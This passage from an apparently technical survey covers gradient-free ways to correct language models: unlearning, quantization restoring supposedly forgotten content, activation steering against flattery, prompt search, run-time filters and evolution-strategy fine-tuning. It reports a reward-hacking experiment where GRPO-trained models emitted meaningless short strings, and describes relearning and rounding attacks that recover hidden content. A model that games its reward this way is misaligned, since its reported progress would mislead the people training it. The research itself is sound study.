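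Finding the neutral output may also require a gradient. When Batorski and colleagues compared ZeroUnlearn with GROM on the invented authors, they optimised a value for each fact, as ROME does. A corrector without gradient access would have to use paired forward passes for this step, or record the output on a real prompt that ends in the desired way.

For 1,000 facts at once, Lin and colleagues switch to a version that adds a matrix found by gradient descent, because their exact formula would require inverting an impractically large matrix. The loss depends only on the edited matrix and on recorded activations, so its gradient can be computed without backpropagating through the model, even if the model is not differentiable.

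### Does rounding bring the content back?

An unlearned model may have lost the content or may only have stopped showing it. Quantization is a simple way to detect some models that still contain it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, took models that had apparently forgotten their forget sets and rounded the weights to 4 bits. For unlearning methods that also protect a retain set, the models showed on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% afterwards.

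Rounding can undo unlearning the same way it erases a small fact edit. If the 4-bit step is 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.43, both values round to 0.4 and the change is lost. An 8-bit step is about a sixteenth as large, so the two values stay distinct.

Unlearning tends to make small changes to a model's weights because its users want to avoid affecting the model's other behavior. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0001 or more for ordinary training, and the retain loss further limits how much the weights change. They got better results by taking larger steps on only the most relevant parts of the model, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

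Batorski and colleagues repeated the test on MUSE Books. After 4-bit rounding, SimNPO's verbatim memory score rose from 0.00 to 72.5, compared with 94.5 for the original model at 4 bits. GROM's score rose from 2.40 to 2.9, and the retrained model's score barely changed.

The GROM paper concludes from a rounding test that GROM removes content instead of hiding it, but the test can't establish that. Content that returns after rounding was never removed, but if it doesn't return, that shows only that the edit was large enough to survive rounding. The content could still be elsewhere in the model, and there is good reason to think it often is. On MUSE, GROM changes only the last four layers, so the first 28 process the novels exactly as before. In the ZsRE test, it changed only the last matrix, which leaves every activation before the logits untouched. An attacker who can read those activations,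 or train a new last matrix, might recover the facts.

Relearning is a harder test, in which an attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few examples from the forget set and checks whether the rest of the content returns. Batorski and colleagues did not run this test on GROM.

### Forgetting by trial and error

Zeroth-order methods can minimise the usual unlearning objective without a closed-form solution. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 7-billion-parameter models. They used the same kind of paired measurement as MobiEdit, but searched over the model's weights instead of a single value vector.

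They wanted to know whether a less precise optimiser makes unlearning more durable, and found that it often does. Doing without gradients was not their aim. The table shows their results on MUSE Books with the NPO loss. Adam is the usual gradient-based optimiser.

| Optimiser | Verbatim memory | After 4-bit rounding | Knowledge of retain set | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
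| Adam | 0 | 48.5 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 | 16.2 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 54.8 | 38.5 |

Before rounding, the zeroth-order model reproduces more of the novels than Adam's model and retains less of the knowledge it was meant to keep. After rounding to 4 bits, it reproduces much less of the novels than Adam's model, but it also retains less than half of the knowledge it was meant to keep, relative to the original model at 4 bits. The zeroth-order search took 22.8 minutes, compared with 18.9 for Adam.

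Relearning gave a similar result. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set, the zeroth-order models had recovered less than those from any other single optimiser in the comparison. On WMDP, Lang and colleagues fine-tuned on 40 forget examples, and the zeroth-order model resisted relearning longest over many passes through them.

Their explanation is randomised smoothing. On average, the paired measurements give the gradient of a smoothed loss,

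f_μ(θ) = average of f(θ + μu) over random directions u

where f is the unlearning objective and μ is the size of the random move. This is the same effect that gave the threshold neuron a slope when noise was added to its weight. To make the smoothed loss low, the model must have forgotten at the neighbouring settings of its weights as well as at the current one. Rounding and relearning both move the weights to a nearby setting, so forgetting of this kind should survive them better.

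The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Lang and colleagues also minimised a smoothed loss using ordinary gradients. Verbatim memory after rounding then fell from 60.5 to 0.6 with a simpler forget loss, but only from 48.5 to 34.5 with NPO. The size of the moves is also a problem. If u has length 1, as in their formula, a random move in 7 billion dimensions changes each weight by about μ/84,000, which is tiny compared with a 4-bit rounding step unless μ is very large.

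The zeroth-order search also ended up in a different region of weight space from Adam. Scores stayed steady across every blend of the Adam-trained model's weights with those of a model trained on only the signs of the gradients, which suggests that these two models lie in the same valley of the loss. Scores did not stay steady when the Adam-trained model was blended with the zeroth-order model.

The hybrid optimiser alternates between the two methods, with 20 Adam steps followed by 20 zeroth-order steps on MUSE Books, and always finishes with zeroth-order steps. Adam does most of the forgetting, and the noisy zeroth-order steps make it harder to undo. The hybrid model's general ability suffered, despite its excellent scores in the table. Its accuracy fell close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing on two tests, from 50.0% to 28.4% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and from 37.3%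 to 23.5% on a set of school science questions.

But damage alone doesn't explain the hybrid's durability. The model trained with Adam did almost as badly on those two tests, and rounding still brought back much of the text. On MUSE News, the hybrid kept most of its general ability. Its verbatim memory score went from 8.9 to 8.4 after rounding, while the Adam model's rose from 0.9 to 34.0.

The hybrid needs gradients for half of its steps, so it can't be used on a non-differentiable model. A forward-only version could start from GROM's edit and finish with zeroth-order steps. GROM would produce most of the forgetting within seconds, giving the zeroth-order search a much better starting point than the original model. Neither group tried this.

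### When the stored weights are integers

GROM's calculations carry over to a model with integer weights. The keys come from forward passes, and the corrector can solve for P in ordinary fractions on another machine. Writing P into the model is harder. In the quantization test, the original weights lay between rounding levels, so a small change sometimes pushed a weight over a boundary. In a model that already stores integers, every weight sits exactly on a level, and simple rounding erases any change smaller than half a step. GROM's 4-bit result is encouraging, but it comes from an easier case, and even there rounding made the side effects worse. GROM's model scored 1.5 points lower on retained knowledge than the original at full precision, and 5.5 points lower when both were at 4 bits.

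As with a fact edit, the corrector could avoid rounding by keeping P in floating point beside the integer matrix. With representation corruption, this takes very little memory because P is rank-one. With token suppression, the rank of P can be as high as the number of distinct tokens to suppress, so for a novel P may need as much storage as a full matrix. ZeroUnlearn's projection works only if the new outputs are exactly perpendicular to the old ones, and rounding the edited weights breaks that condition.

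If the activations are integers too, as in the language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained, rounding may leave the layer's output unchanged after a small edit. The corrector would have to make the edit strong enough to change the rounded output, then measure the result.

Pruning avoids the rounding problem because zero is a valid value on any integer grid. Qiu and colleagues describe selective pruning, which scores each neuron by comparing its activations on the forget set and the retain set, and so needs only forward passes. The corrector can then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, though this also removes any other functions those neurons serve.

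If zeroth-order unlearning on integer weights tries only valid integer settings, every loss it measures is that of the model as deployed, and no later rounding can undo the result. But whole-step changes again make the measurements cruder. Lang and colleagues searched over ordinary floating-point weights, so their results don't show how well this would work on integer weights. An attacker trying to restore the content by relearning would face the same difficulty, since fine-tuning the integer model would also require a search.

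Certified removal does not carry over. It offers a statistical guarantee that the corrected model is almost indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. The classic version makes a single correction called a Newton step:

new θ = θ + H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the forgotten examples, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining ones. The Hessian describes how the loss curves, and so how far the best parameters move when the forgotten examples are removed. Zhang and colleagues call such methods impractical for large language models because H is hard to compute. For 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

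Integer weights and activations add another obstacle besides model size, because they make the loss flat in some places and make it jump in others. The gradient g and the Hessian H are both zero where the loss is flat, so H has no inverse there, and neither exists where the loss jumps. A corrector could estimate the curvature of a smoothed loss from many forward passes, but the guarantee would no longer apply because it depends on the real loss changing smoothly.

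GROM's formula gives the exact contribution of each forgotten example to P, a figure that resembles a certificate. With 400 examples, the largest contribution was 4.2% of the size of the whole edit. The owner can use this figure to see how much a particular deletion request changed the correction, but not how the example changed W during the original training, which is what certified removal has to undo.

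## Can behaviour be changed at run time, with the parameters left alone?

Activation steering changes a model's activations but not its weights, so it avoids the rounding that erases small weight edits, and removing the steering vector restores the original model exactly. The simplest way to find a steering vector requires only averaging and subtraction.

### Steering by difference of means

Suppose a chatbot flatters its users by agreeing with whatever they say. The corrector can build and apply a steering vector in five steps:

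1. Write pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour. In a common version called contrastive activation addition, both texts contain the same two-choice question. One ends with the letter of the flattering answer and the other with the letter of the honest one.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activations at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
3. Average the activations over the flattering texts, and separately over the honest ones.
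4. Subtract the second average from the first.
5. At run time, add a multiple of the result to the activations at the same layer.

If h⁺ stands for the activations on flattering texts and h⁻ for those on honest ones, then:

v = average of h⁺ − average of h⁻

steered activation = h + αv

A positive strength α makes the model flatter more, and a negative one makes it flatter less.

For example, take a layer with two activations. The flattering texts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), which average (4, 1), and the honest ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average (1, 2). The vector v is therefore (3, −1). With α = −0.5, an activation of (4, 2) becomes (2.5, 2.5). If the later layers compute the flattering answer's score by subtracting the second number from the first, the score falls from 2 to 0. If the only other answer is an honest one whose score stays at 0, the probability of the flattering answer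 falls from 88% to 50%.

None of this involves a derivative, so it works just as well on a network of hard thresholds. It is also fast, because one forward pass can record every layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used 900 pairs for flattery, which take only 1,800 passes.

Other methods find the vector by gradient descent. A supervised steering vector, for instance, maximises the probability of a set of desired replies:

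maximise Σ log P(next token of the reply | prompt and reply so far, with v added)

Fitting a steering vector to what the model writes leaves the weights fixed, but it requires backpropagating the error from the output to the steered layer. By contrast, a difference of means only describes how the activations for two sets of texts differ, without checking whether adding it will change the output. Without gradients, a corrector could improve the vector using MobiEdit's paired forward passes, since the vector contains only a few thousand numbers, but this would take far longer than averaging.

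### Choosing the layer and the strength

To choose the layer for each behaviour, Raj first tested strengths of 1 and −1 at every layer, then eight strengths between −2 and 2 at the nine layers around the best one. With 32 layers and 300 test questions, this sweep takes about 41,000 forward passes, or seven minutes at 100 passes per second. The best layers were between a third and half of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5, so each model needs its own sweep.

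Steering strengths don't carry over between models either. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) found that the typical length of the activation vector at the layers they steered was 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and 403 in Gemma 2 9B. Adding a vector of length 5 would be a drastic change in Llama but a change of about 1% in Gemma.

A sweep becomes impractical when a correction combines several vectors, because nine strengths for each of five vectors make 59,049 combinations. *Steer2Adapt* (2026) uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores measured so far and uses it to pick the next combination. It tests 50 combinations spread over the whole range, then 350 chosen using the statistical model. The search needs only the language model's scores, not its derivatives.

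### Prompting usually works better

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could make two Gemma 2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their replies to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

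Across 500 concepts, prompting the model scored 0.89 and difference-of-means steering scored 0.24. The best steering method, which trains its vector by gradient descent, scored 0.54. But a plain supervised steering vector scored only 0.03, so using gradients did not guarantee a good score. Directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into more interpretable features, scored 0.17, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that these directions can beat simple baselines.

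The difference of means was much better at detecting concepts in text, where it was among the best methods tested. A direction that detects a concept reliably can therefore be a poor way to produce it, just as tracing a fact to a layer does not show where to edit it.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on the same kind of task and adds 11 measures of side effects, including general knowledge, maths, social bias and refusals of harmless requests. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did also caused more side effects. Methods without optimisation generally had the worst trade-offs. The table shows some results for Gemma 2 2B, as changes on the same 0-to-2 scales. A-PSR learns directions for all layers and adjusts the strength for each token. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

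| Method | Needs a gradient? | Gain in concept score | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Difference of means | No | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Supervised steering vector | Yes | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| A-PSR | Yes | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

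The comparison is a little unfair to the difference of means, because Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20. Wu and colleagues had found that the method scored 0.30 at layer 10 of this model and only 0.18 at layer 20. But prompting scored about 0.7 in the same test, so the method would still have trailed prompting at a better layer.

Prompting also needs no gradient, and it works without access to activations. If a model follows instructions well, its owner should try a prompt first. Steering is more useful when the model follows instructions poorly or the owner wants to adjust the strength of a behaviour continuously.

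### Side effects of steering a behaviour

Raj tested steering on seven behaviours that an owner might want to change, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Testing two directions for each behaviour in each model gave 56 cases. On questions not used to choose the settings, steering moved the probability of the target answer by 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

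Raj also limited how far accuracy could fall on three general tests. For each case, a program picked the strongest setting within the limit, and Raj then retested it on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 24 of the 56 cases allowed any steering, and 9 of those passed the retest on both behaviour and accuracy. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. Some failures at 1 point were probably noise, because about 1,500 questions per test are too few to rule out such a small loss.

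Abilities that the limit didn't cover declined more. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10 points on average, though with only 64 questions per model, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 cases.

The effects on multiple-choice questions also did not always carry over to written replies, which a language model rated from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the target behaviour. Steering against flattery lowered the score from 2.29 to 1.35, but the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it. An owner who tested the correction only on multiple-choice questions would have missed that it slightly increased hallucination in written replies.

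General tests can also miss damage because of where the vector is added. Bhandari and Wade added theirs only at the last token. The model answers each question on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in a single forward pass, so the vector acted only once and accuracy stayed the same at every strength. When they added it at every token, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to maths problems with written working, where the vector acts again on each new token.

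These problems are difficult to predict. Raj found that the similarity between two steering vectors correlated only weakly (0.29) with how steering one behaviour changed the other, and was almost useless for predicting the size of the change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), however, reports regularities that make side effects predictable before any steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines predictors of whether steering will work at all. One is how closely the differences for individual pairs line up with their average, which a corrector can calculate from activations already recorded.

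### Rounding and saturation

Steering still works well when only a model's weights are quantized. Bhandari and Wade computed steering vectors for full-precision and quantized versions of four models. The quantized models' vectors had a cosine similarity with the full-precision ones, where 1 means the same direction, of at least 0.989 at 8 bits and 0.945 at 4 bits. At 8 bits, changing the sentiment of a model's replies by a given amount reduced its maths accuracy about as much as at full precision. The 4-bit result was inconclusive. For Mistral, 4-bit rounding cut maths accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering.

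Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, steered two models of about 2 billion parameters away from toxic text. At a high strength, a single vector, the difference of means, removed 76% to 85% of the toxicity. A more elaborate method sorts the activations from toxic comments into 32 clusters and gives each cluster its own push, since insults and threats might lie in different regions. This left 37% to 61% less toxicity than the single vector did. The method uses no derivatives of the model, and it still worked with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. However, a nearly uniform push built from the same clusters gave much of the improvement, so the benefit may not come from treating tokens differently.

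*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) found that rounding activations to 8-bit integers disturbed document-search models about as much as rounding weights to 4 bits, and much more than rounding weights to 8 bits. Results for quantized weights alone may therefore be too optimistic for a chip that computes entirely in integers.

In the integer language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained, adding the vector (0.3, 0.9, 2.4) to the activations and rounding the result has the same effect as adding (0, 1, 2). Doubling the strength α changes the rounded vector to (1, 2, 5), which points in a slightly different direction. The effect changes in steps as α increases, because small entries do nothing until α is high enough, then jump by a whole unit.

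The model caps activations at 127, so adding 15 to an activation of 120 raises it by only 7, and more than half of the addition is lost. On ordinary quantized hardware, the owner could reduce this loss by allowing a wider range of values, but *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) explains that a wider range makes each rounding step larger, which increases the rounding error.

Adding the vector before the model rounds is better, if the software allows it. In the integer model, adding 77 to a layer's sum before the division by 256 raises the result by 0.3, so the rounded output goes up by one on about 30% of inputs, and the average increase is correct. Random rounding would also be correct on average, but *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tested it on 4-bit activations and found it worse than ordinary rounding in every model, because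 it roughly doubled the squared error.

### Models that carry a memory

A recurrent model carries a state from each token to the next, so a vector added to the state once keeps acting. In simplified form, the state s changes with each new input x as follows:

new s = A × old s + B × x

If A is 0.9, one unit added to the state shrinks to 0.35 after ten tokens and to 0.005 after fifty. Adding one unit at every token, as is usual in a transformer, would build up towards 10. A strength that is safe for a single addition could therefore be far too high for repeated ones. In Mamba, A also depends on the input, so the effect fades at different speeds in different texts.

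In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) steered both Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model. They took RWKV's state after an instruction to write in French and subtracted its state after an instruction to write in English. Adding half of the difference once, just before the reply, made the model use French to tell a story about dogs. Effects on other behaviours were smaller. Steering Mamba's activations changed the probability of an answer by at most 15 percentage points, and flattery hardly changed. Steering the state and the other activations together had less effect than the sum of steering each alone.

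Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, confirmed that Mamba's state can hold earlier content after that content has become harder to read elsewhere in the model. Changing only the state changed which concept the model named. But when a question required a further step of reasoning from that concept, the model often gave the concept instead of the answer. Wang and Reid found their directions using derivatives, so someone without gradient access would have to use averages, as Paulo and colleagues did.

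Steering requires a set of activations that all of a system's inputs share. A decision tree has no such set, because it sends different inputs down different branches and the tests along one branch have no counterparts in another, so there is nothing to average or subtract. The owner can add a constant to the tree's final score, but that shifts every answer equally and can't target a particular behaviour.

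### Searching for a prompt

A user with access only to a model's inputs and outputs can change its behaviour by changing the prompt. Kuwana, Goto and colleagues searched for prompts that stop CLIP, an image classifier, from recognising certain classes (*Black-Box Forgetting*, 2024). CLIP compares an image with a short text for each class, and their method adds the same learned prompt to every text.

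For classes to keep, the loss is the usual one for classification. For classes to forget, it is

forget loss = −(1/C) Σ log pᵢ

where C is the number of classes and pᵢ is the model's confidence in class i. The loss is lowest when the model is equally unsure about every class. With three classes, confidences of one third each give a loss of 1.10. If the model is 98% sure that a picture shows a dog, the loss is 3.08, and it is also 3.08 if the model is 98% sure that the same picture shows a cat. The search therefore gains nothing by teaching the model to call every dog a cat.

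Kuwana and colleagues minimised the combined loss with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. In each round, it draws 20 candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, measures their losses and moves the distribution towards the best ones. It also stretches the distribution along directions that have worked well. CMA-ES performs poorly when there are many numbers to adjust, and a prompt of four tokens contains 2,048. They reduced these to 40, with 20 shared by all four tokens and 5 specific to each token. A fixed random matrix expands the 40 numbers into a full prompt.

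The task was to make the model forget 40% of the classes in each of four image collections. The table compares the method with gradient descent on a prompt, using the same loss. All figures are percentages.

| Image collection | Error on forgotten classes: before | After search | After gradient descent | Accuracy on kept classes: before | After search | After gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
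| CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 89.1 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.2 | 93.4 | 99.8 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | 46.2 | 89.3 | 98.1 | 46.4 | 44.8 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet30 | 1.2 | 95.9 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 |

These are strong results for a search without gradients. Accuracy on the kept classes mostly rose, probably because the loss rewarded it directly, so the figures are little evidence of what happens to classes in neither group. The search also needs many queries. For CIFAR-10 it ran 400 rounds of 20 candidates, and scoring each candidate on all 160 training images would take at least 1.28 million classifications.

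The method also isn't fully black-box, because its search produces lists of numbers that stand in for words, and most commercial interfaces accept only text. Kuwana and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A user restricted to text would have to search over actual words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts.

### Corrections that act only when needed

A prompt found by search affects every input, whereas other measures act only on requests related to the fault. Qiu and colleagues use the term inference-time unlearning for methods that make a model forget by adjusting its inputs or outputs. The simplest is a filter, which checks each request or reply and blocks the unwanted ones. A subtler method, embedding-corrupted prompts, uses a classifier to pick out requests about the forbidden subject and adds noise to the vectors that represent their words, so the model answers as if it had been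 given a different question. In-context unlearning instead puts the example to be forgotten into the prompt with a wrong label, alongside other examples with correct labels.

SERAC, a method for editing facts, keeps corrections in a separate memory. A small classifier checks whether any stored correction applies to a question. If one does, a second small model answers using that correction. Otherwise the original model answers exactly as it would have without SERAC. Training the two small models normally takes gradients, but none pass through the original model, so it could be a decision tree or a remote service.

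The precision of all these triggered measures depends on the classifier. When few requests concern the fault, even a filter with a low error rate can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 50 concern the fault. A filter that catches 98% of those and wrongly stops 0.5% of the others will block 49 bad requests and about 500 harmless ones. The classifier can also miss an unusual wording, and the original fault then appears unchanged.

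### Is a hidden fault a fixed fault?

The main objection to run-time measures is that they hide a fault without removing it from the weights. Anyone who obtains the model without its filter, steering vector or prompt also gets the fault. This objection is decisive for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can delete the extra code. It also matters when the law requires the removal of someone's data. Kuwana and colleagues suggest that their method could help with the right to be forgotten, but they distinguish it from unlearning because their prompt only stops the model from recognising a class.

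Changing a model's weights to make it unlearn content doesn't guarantee that the content is gone. In some unlearned models, rounding the weights brought back most of the supposedly forgotten text. A run-time measure leaves the fault in the weights too, but the owner at least knows it is still there.

Speed and reversibility also matter more without gradient access. An owner can compute a steering vector in minutes or add a memory entry in seconds, and can withdraw either if it causes trouble. A correction that applies only when triggered leaves all other behaviour intact while it is inactive, which no change to shared weights can guarantee. A steering vector that is always on can affect other behaviour, as the drop in maths accuracy shows, unless the owner adds a trigger.

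A well-tested run-time correction may be enough for a service that runs only on its owner's machines, if the trigger is accurate and someone keeps checking it. Once a model leaves those machines, the correction can only limit the damage while the owner looks for a change to the weights.

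## Can search replace gradients in corrective fine-tuning?

Corrective fine-tuning changes the weights, so the fix stays with the model wherever it runs. It also suits faults that involve more than a single fact, such as a habit of giving long-winded answers. It usually computes a gradient at every step, but evolution strategies (ES) and other zeroth-order methods use measured scores instead. On pretrained language models, these methods often do about as well as gradient-based training, although they usually take many more steps.

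### How noise gives a flat model a slope

At w = 0.40, the threshold neuron is below its threshold of 0.5 and never fires without noise. Adding random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to w makes it fire in about 16% of tries. The firing probability has a slope of about 2.4 with respect to w at this point, so increasing w by 0.01 makes the neuron fire in about 2.4 more tries per 100.

ES can estimate this rate without differentiating anything. Let F be the score of a try (1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't), σ the size of the noise, and ε a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then:

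slope of the average score = average of F(w + σε) × ε / σ

Only tries with ε above 1 succeed, and their average ε is about 1.53. The other tries score 0, so they add nothing to the slope, which is 0.159 × 1.53 / 0.1, or about 2.4. The slope is positive because the successful tries all had a higher w than usual, so w should go up. An estimate from 30 tries is typically off by about 1.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the threshold is ten standard deviations away, and practically no try would reach it. With a standard deviation of 1, the slope drops to 0.4, and the average score is a poor guide to how the neuron behaves without noise. The average also keeps rising after w passes 0.5, because noise still pushes some tries back below the threshold. ES therefore tends to move w well past the threshold, which makes the correction harder to undo by accident.

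Sarkar and colleagues prove that the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient if the noise on each weight shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of parameters d grows. This result is useful for a smooth model. But if the score is flat around the current weights, the ordinary gradient is zero, so the noise has to be large enough to cross some thresholds where the score changes.

### The update for a whole model

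A model with billions of weights needs one random number per weight. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models of up to 8 billion parameters this way. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw N sets of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N.
2. For each set, add σεₙ to the weights θ, run this altered copy on a batch of examples, and record its score Rₙ.
3. Subtract the average score from each Rₙ and divide by the standard deviation of the scores to get Zₙ.
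4. Update the weights: θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ

The step size α includes the factor 1/σ from the formula for the neuron. The update moves the weights towards copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below average.

Storing 30 sets of noise for a large model would take 30 times as much memory as the model. Qiu and colleagues store only the seeds of the random number generator and use them to regenerate the same noise when needed. The program adds the noise to the weights one layer at a time and subtracts it after the test, so fine-tuning takes little more memory than running the model.

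### One direction per step

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, had already fine-tuned whole language models with a simpler method, MeZO. It uses the two-point estimate that MobiEdit later applied to a value vector, which measures the loss a small distance along a random vector in both directions. MeZO's random vector has an entry for every weight. Each step tries only one random vector, so it takes two forward passes. On an 80-gigabyte graphics card, MeZO could fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model, about 11 times the size of the largest that backpropagation could fine-tune on the same card.

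A MeZO correction also takes up very little space, because it can be stored as a random seed and one number per training step. Anyone with the original model can rebuild the corrected one from that record, without running the model or seeing the training data. For a 66-billion-parameter model trained for 20,000 steps, the record is smaller than 0.1 megabytes.

### Why billions of parameters don't make search hopeless

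In the worst case, a method like MeZO slows down in proportion to the number of parameters. A random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so most of each step is sideways movement. With d parameters, the squared length of the gradient estimate is about d times that of the gradient itself. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, this movement raises it, so the step size has to be d times smaller and progress slows by the same factor. A 13-billion-parameter model would then need about 8 trillion steps to match 625 gradient steps.

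Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B with MeZO for 20,000 steps. On 7 of 11 tasks, the best MeZO variant beat, matched, or came within 1% of gradient fine-tuning, using a twelfth of the memory.

Their explanation is that sideways movement does no harm in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and a pretrained model has very many of those. They measure this with the effective rank:

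r = sum of the curvatures in all directions / largest curvature

For example, if a loss has curvatures of 10, 5 and 5 in three directions and is flat in all the others, r is 2. Adding a million directions with a curvature of 0.00001 each raises r only to 3. Malladi and colleagues proved that when r is small, the slowdown depends on r instead of d.

Measuring r for a large language model takes too much compute, so the evidence is indirect. Restricting the search to a small adapter, with a tiny fraction of the parameters, hardly sped it up. If the number of parameters were the main obstacle, the speed-up would have been enormous. Earlier work also found that fine-tuning can succeed when it adjusts fewer than 200 numbers.

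The argument assumes that pre-training has already brought the model close to the new task, and MeZO worked only with prompts that made the task resemble ordinary text. Corrections that teach a model something its pre-training did not prepare it for could be much slower. Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch requires large populations. The proof also assumes a smooth loss, so for a model with thresholds or integer weights it can apply only to the loss averaged over noise.

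MeZO is still slower than gradient descent, usually taking tens of times as many steps according to *FZOO* (2025). FZOO reduces the number of forward passes by a factor of three on average by testing a batch of random changes together and adjusting the step size to how much their losses vary.

### Fine-tuning with 30 copies

Earlier ES experiments used 10,000 or more perturbed copies per update for networks with at most a few million parameters. Qiu and colleagues used 30 for models a thousand times larger. If the loss were perfectly smooth, an update from 30 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model would have a correlation of only about 0.00007 with the true gradient. Qiu and colleagues suggest that so few copies are enough because few directions in parameter space matter, but have not tested this.

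Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The score depends only on the final answer. They compared ES with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which sample replies from the model and then use backpropagation to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

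Across seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better of two versions of GRPO. All methods evaluated the same number of training examples. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model but used the same ES settings for all of them. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved from 0.1% to 14.4% accuracy with ES but reached at most 0.5% with reinforcement learning.

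Results on other tasks are much closer. Qiu and colleagues (ICML 2026) described ES as competitive with strong reinforcement learning methods on maths problems. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Averaged over five models, standard ES reached 72.1%, GRPO 73.3%, and the paper's improved version of ES 73.5%. ES can therefore replace reinforcement learning on these tasks, but Countdown probably exaggerates its advantage.

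### Making a model less wordy

Solving puzzles is a new skill, whereas a correction usually changes one habit. Qiu and colleagues came closest to this when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to give shorter answers. For each question they supplied the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary color, and scored the reply by length alone:

score = −|length of the reply − length of the shortest correct answer|

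Any three characters would earn full marks for that question, so the experiment tests whether a method makes the intended change or just exploits the score (reward hacking).

They also measured how far each corrected model had moved from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if both models give the same probabilities to every next token, and it grows as those probabilities move apart. GRPO can include a penalty on this divergence, but ES used no such penalty. The table shows averages and standard deviations over four runs of 1,000 iterations. The averages leave out models that hacked the reward. Higher rewards and lower divergences are better.

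| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Did any run hack the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty of 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| ES, noise of 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, noise of 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

With the larger noise, ES earned about the same reward as penalised GRPO and moved the model about half as far. Its results also varied much less between runs. Without a large enough penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols.

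Qiu and colleagues think ES resists hacking because it improves the average score of many nearby models. A set of weights that exploits a loophole usually has neighbours that don't, so the average around it is poor. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few runs of one task. They also measured divergence on prompts for that same task, so the result is weak evidence about forgetting on other tasks, which they list among their next steps.

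### Teaching a model to know what it knows

Some faults show up only when two answers are compared. For example, a model may say that it knows a fact and then get it wrong when asked. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used ES to correct this. In separate conversations, they asked each altered copy for a fact, such as which city the actor David Soul comes from, and whether it knew the answer.

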